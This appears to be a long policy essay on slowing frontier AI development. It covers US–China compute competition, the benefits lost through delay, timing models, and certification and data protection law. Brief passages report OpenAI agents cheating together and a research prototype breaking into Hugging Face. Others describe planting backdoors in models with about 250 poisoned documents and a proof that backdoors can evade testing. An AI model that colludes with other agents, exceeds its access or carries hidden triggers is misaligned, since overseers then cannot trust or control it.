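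A country with far less compute can still be close behind in models. RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. China has enough compute for a few training runs of that size, but it can't run as many experiments or serve as many users as American companies can.

### Can the US slow down alone?

Parrack thinks a slowdown would hand over the lead. American companies would research new models below full speed, for instance under a cap on research compute, but would keep selling and using their existing models. The leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as a comparable Chinese one. Parrack roughly estimates that its research is only 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. On that estimate, research speed grows with about the square root of compute.

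The American laboratory could therefore keep up with its Chinese rival using about 29% of its compute (1/3.5), and use the other 71% for security, safety research and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and extend its lead, with 43% of its compute left.

Parrack adds that the US could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good, enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker. Suppose the US had nine units of compute to China's one, and China put half of its unit into research. If one American company matched that amount, the US would have 8.5 units left for everything else to China's 0.5, or about 17 times as much. If four American companies each used half a unit for research, the US would have 7 units left, and the ratio would be 14.

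Racing also isn't always faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has had to warn more than 100 organisations about what its agents did. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these problems.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. Perhaps the most serious is that China could pool its compute while American companies remain rivals, because this would take only a decision by the Chinese government. If China merged three laboratories of equal size, the American edge in compute would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and by the same square-root rule the American laboratory would be only about 8% faster.

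Export controls might also fail while the US is slowing down. The AI Futures Project estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Without that extra cost, the same money would buy 1.6 times as much compute, and a US advantage of nine to one would shrink to about 5.6 to one. That is still a big lead, but Chinese companies might well spend more if they could buy the best chips.

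Finally, the US might lose its lead by accident, because nobody knows exactly how far behind China is, and Chinese companies can keep their best models secret, as American ones do. If an American laboratory discovered it was three months behind and went back to working 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it would catch up in a little over three months. But if AI does much of the research, the country with the better model also works faster, and the gap could grow before the laboratory closed it.

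The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, is less hopeful. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the US probably needs an international deal. Lifland would stop research on more capable models as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China's government seemed determined to race, the US would resume this research, but only as fast as it had to, while trying to slow China down. Amodei rejects such a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop such models first.

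Parrack and Lifland could both be right. If American laboratories slowed to China's pace, work that would have taken them one year would take 1.9 years, a gain of about 11 months. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) get a similar figure with a different method. They estimate that a 15% cap on the compute used to make models more capable would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, and think this is most likely too little. A year would give a company considerable time to protect its weights, but it is little time for researchers to learn how to control a superintelligence.

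### What people in China say

China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Zhuang and Sheehan (2026), finds that the attacks were mostly about how Amodei and others talk about China and hardly addressed pacing itself. Amodei had asked the US to tighten export controls on chips and crack down on Chinese distillation so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. State newspapers took this as a plan to hold Chinese companies back and then set the world's rules without China.

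The timing supports this reading. When Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand AI employees spoke of slowing down in June and July, some Chinese media reported it, but the government made no statement. It responded only after an essay named the Chinese Communist Party as the main rival. The government may instead have ignored the earlier calls because they came from less prominent people or asked for less.

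Zhuang and Sheehan found scepticism among Chinese technology and policy experts, but not outright rejection. Many doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that a slowdown would work. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about the most advanced models and interested in pacing as one response.

The experts quoted in the Global Times are harsher, though a state newspaper chose them. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Qi that no company will really slow down, because "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Johnson and Ma would both expect the other side to keep going.

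At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount". According to Faisal, Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. That exception could be large, since an AI system that builds its own successor might well fall under it. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, with safety rules as strict as those in aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set for it.

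Chinese companies' intentions are less clear. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. But he also says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on what American laboratories learn about alignment and security. This supports part of the American fear, because a company that relies on others for safety methods may not have them when it needs them. It also means that Chinese companies would have less to build on if American companies slowed down.

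### Throttling as a bargaining threat

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never agree to a deal that freezes the two countries' present positions, because it would leave China behind for good. The paper therefore argues that the US should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese companies, for example by selling them fewer advanced chips, and to give up the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down.

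Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100 and that a deal freezing the American lead would leave China with a 15% chance of winning it. Racing would give China a 40% chance, but its leaders count the added danger as a loss of 10. Racing is then worth 30 to them and the deal only 15, so they refuse the deal. Throttling that cut China's chance of winning a race to less than 25% would make the deal more attractive than racing. The US could also offer China better terms. A deal that gave both countries an equal chance would be worth 50 to China, so it would need no threat, but it would give up the lead that Johnson and Bessent want to protect.

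Anthropic prefers to increase the American lead before negotiating. In a 2026 essay, it says the US is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first defends its compute advantage. Salib and Goldstein's point about second place suggests a problem with this plan, because the larger the lead a deal would preserve, the less China would gain by signing.

Carrying out such threats can hurt the US as well, and China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of the rare earths that many American manufacturers need. For the threats to work, China would also have to believe that the US would slow down and would withdraw them if China did the same. If Chinese leaders expect restrictions whatever they do, they have no reason to comply.

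### Theft and inspection

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal it. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. Harjas concludes that the US should not let its companies develop more advanced models until they can keep out state hackers, which makes rivalry with China a reason to slow down.

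Chinese companies can also copy American models without breaking in. Bessent told Congress that they distil American models, and argued that the US needs more open-source models of its own to compete (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Releasing such models might win customers from Chinese ones, but it would also let Chinese companies download the weights.

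The more Chinese companies rely on copying American work, the less China gains when the US slows down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest asking how large the gap would be if the US slowed down, and separating what Chinese companies develop themselves from what they get through American models, smuggled chips and espionage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

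For example, suppose the US is six months ahead, both countries are advancing at the same speed, and the US then halves its speed. The table shows how long the lead would last.

| Source of China's progress | China's speed after the US slows | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| All its own work | 100% | 12 months |
| 60% its own, 40% copied | 80% | 20 months |
| 60% its own, and the US stops all copying | 60% | 5 years |

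These percentages are invented too, and Chinese companies would probably replace some of what they could no longer copy. But the percentages illustrate why Amodei wants to stop distillation and chip smuggling before slowing down much, and why the US alone couldn't get Lifland's "many years" unless it stopped nearly all copying. If Parrack is right that American laboratories do research almost twice as fast, and Chinese models still stay only months behind, copying is probably part of the reason.

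A deal would also depend on whether each side could detect cheating. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that auditors check how each American company uses its compute. They consider basic checks too weak for a real slowdown, but think stronger ones could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap could use about 21% without being caught. That might be tolerable between American competitors, but the US and China would need similar access to each other's data centres, and neither has offered it.

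So far the two governments have agreed to much less. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert system relies on each government to report its own accidents.

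## What would be lost by waiting, and what would the time buy?

A slowdown would preserve most of what AI has already done for medicine, because that work came from existing models or specialized ones. The greater loss would be whatever the next models might do, which nobody can measure in advance. Whether a year's delay is worth it depends mostly on how bad a disaster we expect and whether anyone would use the year well.

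### What AI has delivered so far

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He feels the urgency personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The measured results are more modest, though some are impressive. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard published cases, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). General physicians got 22% right without references and 36% with textbooks and the internet. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

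Hospitals would normally send the study's hard cases to specialists, but no specialists took part. Nori, Daswani and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), that they could not count false alarms because none of the patients was healthy. Microsoft will next test whether its diagnostic system can sort patients in an emergency department's waiting room, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

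*Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) points out that most of the diagnostic system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 49% on its own. The company's o3, released about a year later, scored 79%, and the panel raised that only to 82%. A year's delay in 2024 would therefore have postponed a real improvement. The following year seems to have brought a smaller one, since the 2025 system had already reached 86% at its most expensive setting, though Microsoft may not have scored the two versions in the same way. A pause that began today would leave all these models in use.

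Rentosertib, the most advanced drug found with generative AI, did not need a frontier model. It is meant to treat a lung-scarring disease that kills half of its patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval. The company reports that in an earlier trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. It found the drug's target in 2019 and designed the drug with its own specialized tools (American Pharmaceutical Review, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*).

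Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company expects results in December 2029 and, if all goes well, approval in September 2030. Its chief executive said AI can cut the search for a candidate drug to between 9 and 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". A delay can still do harm, because a drug discovered a year later will usually reach patients a year later, however long the trials take.

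Mathematics depends much more on the newest models. The proof of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 came from a model that OpenAI had not released. A year's delay would have postponed that proof, but it is hard to say what anyone outside mathematics would have lost.

Studies of AI's effect on productivity have had mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that customer-support workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour with an assistant based on GPT-3, a model from 2020. In early 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. AI programming tools have improved a great deal since then, so that result is weak evidence about today's. But the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust estimates of lost productivity that are based on users' impressions.

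### How much safer would a year have to make us?

Let *B* be the benefit lost through a year's delay and *H* the damage from a disaster, measured in the same units. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than

$$\frac{B}{H}.$$

The reduction has to last. A delay that merely moves the same disaster from 2027 to 2028 gains very little.

In the table, $300 billion stands for the "hundreds of billions" that Amodei thinks a hijacking of the internet could cost. About 62 million people die each year from all causes. The other figures are assumptions.

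| Lost through a year's delay | Damage from the disaster | Reduction needed in its chance |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $300 billion | 3.3 percentage points |
| $100 billion, about 0.1% of world output | $300 billion | 33 points |
| $1 trillion | $300 billion | No reduction is enough |
| $100 billion | $3 trillion | 3.3 points |
| 620,000 lives, 1% of a year's deaths | 8 billion lives | 0.008 points |
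| 62 million lives, all of a year's deaths | 8 billion lives | 0.8 points |

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the disaster it might prevent. If the disaster is a $300 billion attack, and a year of better models would add 0.1% to world output, the delay is justified only if it lowers the probability of the attack by at least about 33 percentage points. For human extinction, a reduction of less than one percentage point would be enough, even on the extreme assumption that AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year.

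Leaks of personal data can hardly justify delaying the whole industry. If a model exposed a million patients' records and each patient suffered $1,000 of harm, the total would be $1 billion, far less than most estimates of what a general delay would cost. But a hospital that postpones its own model for a year might lose only $1 million of staff time, so the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of such a leak by more than 0.1 percentage points.

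### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed argument that waiting is expensive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reverse ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

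$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. To find out how long to wait, Bostrom assumes that the chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls steadily at a rate *r* as safety research advances. Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40, which a successful launch would lower to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The best time to launch is then

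$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or at once if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some results.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

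Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually short. Waiting gains nothing if research makes almost no progress, and a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast, because most of the work is soon done. Long waits are best only when the pace of research is between these extremes.

However, the results depend heavily on the death rate. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76%. The model uses the higher rate because it treats everyone as equally likely to die at any time, when in fact most people die old. With the real rate, the best wait in the case of a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to more than ten years. (The rate will rise as today's population ages, but only slowly over the first decade.)

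Bostrom also counts only people alive today. If future generations count too, extinction would be a far greater loss than a few decades of ordinary deaths, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could then be worth it. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the paper leaves out important factors that would affect the best overall timing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

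An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher one. Better safety methods may therefore lead such people to launch sooner, which would cancel some of the safety gained.

### Was there anything to do with the time in 2023?

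Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with it. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much, so studying them to learn about the dangers of stronger ones was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

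Bostrom's model supports a late pause too. Once a dangerous system exists, researchers can test it directly instead of guessing what it will be like. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress at that point, followed by perhaps a year of fairly fast progress. A pause that comes too early may also seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to accept another.

But the people who called for restraint earlier did have uses in mind for the time. The 2023 open letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use a six-month pause to agree on safety rules that outsiders would audit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues were worried about privacy and data poisoning, which researchers could already study in 2022. Carlini and colleagues had extracted personal data from GPT-2 the year before, and developers knew how to train models with differential privacy.

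Some important discoveries came later than they had to. Souly and colleagues did not show until October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor regardless of the model's size. Their largest model took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than 1% of what Google had used for PaLM in 2022. Someone could have run that experiment three years earlier, before developers trained a generation of models on text that nobody had checked.

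Researchers didn't need a pause to do this work, and they did most of it while companies built larger models. But a pause would have let developers learn the results before choosing their training data. Amodei is right that researchers could not have learned from the models of 2023 how a swarm of agents would behave, but they could have learned a good deal about leaks and poisoning.

### What the time could produce

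The table lists security and privacy work that a year could advance, with a sign in each case that the work had succeeded.

| Work | What developers or others could do in a year | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Patched software | Find flaws with unreleased models and help small organisations install the fixes | Hospitals install urgent fixes in days rather than weeks |
| Guarded weights | Limit outgoing traffic and the number of staff with access | A hired team tries to steal the weights, and the company notices and stops it |
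| Private training | Train larger models that protect everything a person wrote | The gap with ordinary training shrinks from about five years |
| Vetted datasets | Record where each document came from and check more of them | The developer finds harmless test documents that outsiders planted |
| Independent tests | Let outsiders examine models before staff use them | A bad result delays or changes the model |

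It is easy to measure effort instead of results. A software maker can publish a thousand patches that hospitals never install, and an AI developer can double its security spending without becoming any harder to steal from. To avoid this, governments or developers could set the targets before the slowdown starts and let outsiders judge whether developers have met them.

A year would help some of this work much more than the rest. A company can restrict access to its weights in months, but checking text is slow. At ten hours a book, 10,000 people could check about two million books in a year. That is around 200 billion words, enough to train a 10-billion-parameter model at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Such a model could be useful to a hospital but would not replace a frontier model.

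Tests can also give false reassurance. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time, so five passes hardly help to tell them apart. A system with an 80% risk would almost never pass all five. Tests like these are good at catching very dangerous systems, but they can't show that a system is safe enough. They are also useless if the developer has already decided to go ahead.

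### Would a pause only store up a jump?

Bostrom also raises the overhang objection. If a pause stops companies from training new models while chips and methods keep improving, the companies will be able to make a huge leap when the pause ends, and people will have had no chance to get used to the models in between.

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs would normally grow fivefold a year, and better methods would make each operation three times as productive. Effective compute would then grow 15-fold a year. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards could use 225 times (15²) as much effective compute as the last one before it. The new model would be no more capable than if there had been no pause, but developers would have reached it in a single step.

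The models in between can matter a lot for security. OpenAI learned from the July break-in that its agents cheated together and that its monitoring was too slow. If it had skipped those models, it might have learned this from a far more capable group of agents. But software that people patched during the pause would stay patched, so the jump to more capable models might do less damage.

For the jump to be that large, companies have to keep buying chips they can't use for training. Many investors would refuse to pay for that. If companies spent no more on training than before, and computation per dollar doubled over the two years, they would have only twice the compute. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers could not try them at full scale. If methods became three times as productive instead of nine times, the total jump would be sixfold, less than the 15-fold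 advance of a single ordinary year.

A slowdown that lets companies keep selling their existing models has a different weakness, because the companies keep their chips and continue to earn money from them. A company that dropped the 15% cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean studied could raise its research compute almost sevenfold overnight. Governments can prevent such a jump by raising the cap in steps, with tests after each step, but only if they still control the cap when companies want it removed.

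A worse problem with a very long pause, which Bostrom mentions as an extreme case, is that dangerous models might eventually run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them. Training would also get cheaper. At the rates used earlier, with better methods making training three times as efficient each year and computation per dollar doubling every two years, a training run that now costs $300 million would cost about $50,000 after six years. A government that wanted a long pause would therefore have to keep lowering any limit on compute or slow the research that makes training cheaper.

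## Which rules would make approval depend on security and privacy?

In Europe and the United States, a developer can usually train and release a large model without asking permission. The laws there mostly require developers to describe their precautions and report accidents, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. European data protection law has delayed some training, but only on certain data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted a much stricter rule that would treat a large model as illegal until its developer showed that it complied with the law.

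### Illegal until certified

The 2023 version of the paper proposes that regulators presume every large model breaks data protection or anti-discrimination law, even without evidence of a particular violation. To sell a model, its developer would need a certificate from an independent and well-funded agency. The burden of proof would move to developers because they have the data and the money. For example, a charity that suspects a chatbot of leaking medical records can't see what the developer trained it on and may not be able to afford experts.

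In the 2022 version, El-Mhamdi and colleagues asked less of regulators and more of developers than in the 2023 version. They wanted audits before large-scale deployment, as with drugs and vaccines, but did not ask regulators to presume non-compliance. Their moratorium covered the large-scale "development, deployment and commercialization" of these models, while the 2023 moratorium leaves out development.

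That word matters for models that a company does not release, such as the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Only a ban on development would have stopped OpenAI from training it. But such a ban would also stop researchers from training large models to find out how they fail.

Neither moratorium has an end date. Both cover any large model trained mainly on what very different users write or do, which would include the systems that recommend videos and choose advertisements.

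The researchers also want governments and companies to pay for large public datasets of vetted material, especially records of what people think an AI should do. These would make it easier to build a model without scraping the web, though they wouldn't slow anyone down. To keep out fake accounts, the researchers suggest "proof of personhood", a digital identity that each person can hold only once. This would stop one person from posing as a thousand, but a real person could still write 250 poisoned documents unless developers also limited how much they took from each person.

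In a footnote, El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for laws that require an epsilon much smaller than 1. This demand would slow developers the most. No large model on sale is known to meet that standard, and even VaultGemma's guarantee falls short of it. Judging by McKenna and colleagues' scaling curves, such a law would in effect set a very low limit on the size of models trained on personal data.

### What could a certifier test?

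If no accurate model can be guaranteed secure, a certifier has to promise something less, and could start by counting failures in random tests. When *n* tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data and found none that it had memorized, so the rate is probably below three in a million. But the training data contained about 13 billion passages, so a rate just under that limit would still mean about 39,000 memorized passages. This is reassuring for the average person, but less so for someone whose secret is in one of them. The limit also assumes random tests, and an attacker doesn't choose questions at random.

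Certifiers can't find every fault by questioning a model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that testers would need an impossibly large number of questions to expose. A certifier would therefore have to inspect the training as well as the model. It could check where the data came from, who could change the code, and whether the program added as much noise as the developer claims. The privacy parameter epsilon is a property of the training process, so an inspector can verify it from the code and logs but can't measure it by talking to the chatbot.

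China already checks public chatbots before their release. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to sample their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, a category that includes a good deal of political speech. It also requires a manual check of at least 4,000 items. That may be enough to find common material, but it would probably miss poisoned documents. In their largest experiment, Souly and colleagues hid 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million. A random check of 4,000 documents would have had less than a 1% chance of finding even one.

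The researchers compare AI models with aircraft and drugs. Both comparisons support the idea that the maker should have to prove its case, but neither fits very well. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test that directly, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from how often each part fails and how the parts depend on one another, but no comparable theory exists for a language model.

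Drug regulators rely less on theory. They approve drugs with known side effects if the benefits are greater, then keep collecting reports from doctors because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. An AI regulator could do the same. However, patients encounter a drug's rare harms by chance, whereas attackers deliberately search for the rare question that makes a model fail.

Safes may be a better comparison. A laboratory certifies that skilled people with certain tools failed to open a safe within, say, 15 or 30 minutes, not that the safe is unbreakable. An AI certificate could state that ten experts with a million dollars of computing failed to extract a private address in a month. The certificate would have to expire, because attackers' tools improve.

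Somebody has to write such standards and train the auditors before a law can rely on them. If the law's deadline comes first, either every model will fail or every model will pass. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law reads like a list of duties but leaves out the earlier steps that the most important ones, including evaluations and outside audits, depend on.

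Certification would delay products more than it slowed research. If it took six months, each model would reach the public six months later, but the developer could train the next one in the meantime. After the first delay, new models would arrive as often as before. To slow the growth of capability, a regulator would have to require the developer to get each model certified before training the next.

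### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already puts part of the burden of proof on developers, because anyone who uses personal data must be able to show that they comply. But a company can usually start without approval. It has to consult the regulator first only if its own assessment finds a high risk that it can't reduce. The regulator then has 8 weeks to reply, or 14 in complicated cases. A company can avoid the wait by concluding that it has reduced the risk.

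A developer also needs a lawful basis for training on personal data. It can't realistically ask a billion people for consent, so it will usually claim a "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how to judge such claims in its Opinion 28/2024. The interest must be lawful and real, the developer must need the data to pursue it, and people's interests must not outweigh the developer's.

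The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows a company to use only the personal data necessary for its purpose, but it is hard to judge how much data is necessary for a language model. If more data always makes a model slightly better, a developer can argue that all of it is necessary. The principle is easier to apply to specific details such as phone numbers. A model doesn't need real ones to learn what a phone number looks like, so a regulator can reasonably expect the developer to remove them.

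People can also ask a company to erase their data. Deleting a page from a training set is simple, but a model already trained on it may still retain the information. The unlearning methods that Wei and colleagues tried also damaged the model's other knowledge, and retraining for each request would be far too expensive. A developer can filter the model's answers to hide the information, but it remains in the weights.

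Whether the right to erasure reaches the weights at all depends on whether the model is anonymous. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, only relations between fragments of words. The Board disagreed that this is always so. Under its opinion, a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone might reasonably use:

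- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model
- that a user could obtain such data through questions, on purpose or by accident

VaultGemma might pass this test. The ordinary models that Wei and colleagues trained would have trouble passing, because an attacker could recover details of biographies that were repeated in the training data. A Munich court considered a similar question in a copyright case in November 2025 and found that OpenAI's models contained the song lyrics they had memorized.

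If a model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. This gives developers a good reason to use differential privacy. If a model isn't anonymous, another company that wants to use it should check whether its developer trained it lawfully.

Regulators have sometimes acted on these rules. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI take ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 and fined the company €15 million in December 2024, which OpenAI challenged. Meta's case is a better test of whether the law can slow training. In June 2024, after a request from the Irish regulator, Meta postponed training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta began the training in May 2025, a few days after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to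 pursue it that would work as well.

So the law delayed that training by about 11 months. But during that time Meta released large new models trained on other data. Data protection law can keep some people's words out of a model for a while without making the model smaller.

The European Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would relax the GDPR. It would state explicitly that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, unless people's own interests outweigh them. It would also let developers leave some sensitive data in a training set if removing it took disproportionate effort, as long as they kept it out of the model's answers. Both changes would make the GDPR less useful for holding back large models.

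### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can also order a company to destroy what it made with unlawful data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, and in 2022 to the company formerly called Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through a diet app. Opinion 28/2024 says that European regulators may order a company to delete a dataset or the model itself. No regulator seems to have ordered the deletion of a frontier language model.

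Unlike most privacy penalties, the threat of a deletion order grows with the cost of the model. If a training run costs $70 million and there is a 5% chance that a regulator will order the company to delete the result, the expected loss is $3.5 million. It is therefore worth spending up to that much to make sure the data are lawful. For a $1 billion run with the same risk, the expected loss is $50 million.

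However, a regulator may be unwilling to order the deletion of a model that hospitals and schools use every day. Deletion also comes too late if someone has already downloaded the weights. The threat of deletion is therefore most believable before release, when regulators know least about the model. It would probably make developers check their data more carefully, but it is unlikely to make them train smaller models.

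### Security duties in the EU, California and New York

Three laws deal directly with the security of large models, and the table shows what each requires. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Law | Main security duties | In force | Highest fine | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware, tests, reports of serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |
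| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, explain how the company protects unreleased weights, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar plan, reports of incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |

The European law is the strongest because the Commission can restrict a dangerous model or have it withdrawn from the market. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But the law has no procedure for stopping a training run. And because it applies to models that companies put on the European market, it may not cover a prototype that a company in California uses only internally.

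The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the vague requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity more specific. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to keep out, including criminals and their own staff, and protect their models' weights against them. This standard is close to the third of RAND's five security levels. Signatories also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

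This is the closest that European or American rules come to setting a condition on training. The company decides what is acceptable, although the Commission can question its reasoning. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it obeys the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The four risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess are hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They don't include risks to personal data.

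The Californian law mainly makes companies keep their own promises. The state can fine a company for training a stronger model without waiting for better security, but only if the company's plan said it would wait. A $1 million fine is just over 1% of the 2024 cost of the chips for a training run at the law's threshold. Some recent frontier models may fall below that threshold.

The version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

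Reporting duties help only if the company notices the incident, which both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to do in 2026. Neither American law is likely to delay a training run for longer than it takes to write the documents. The EU might delay a release, but a company can launch the model everywhere else first and continue development while Europeans wait.

### Promises made to the White House

American companies first made promises like these in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), where they committed to letting insiders and outsiders look for dangers in new models, such as hacking ability. The companies intended to keep this commitment until regulations covered the same ground, but no federal regulations have done so.

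On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites companies to submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares this with a Biden-era requirement that his administration revoked in January 2025. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a classified benchmark determines which models the order covers, so outsiders can't easily tell who ought to take part. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that companies consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. Doing so would delay products by up to a month without slowing training.

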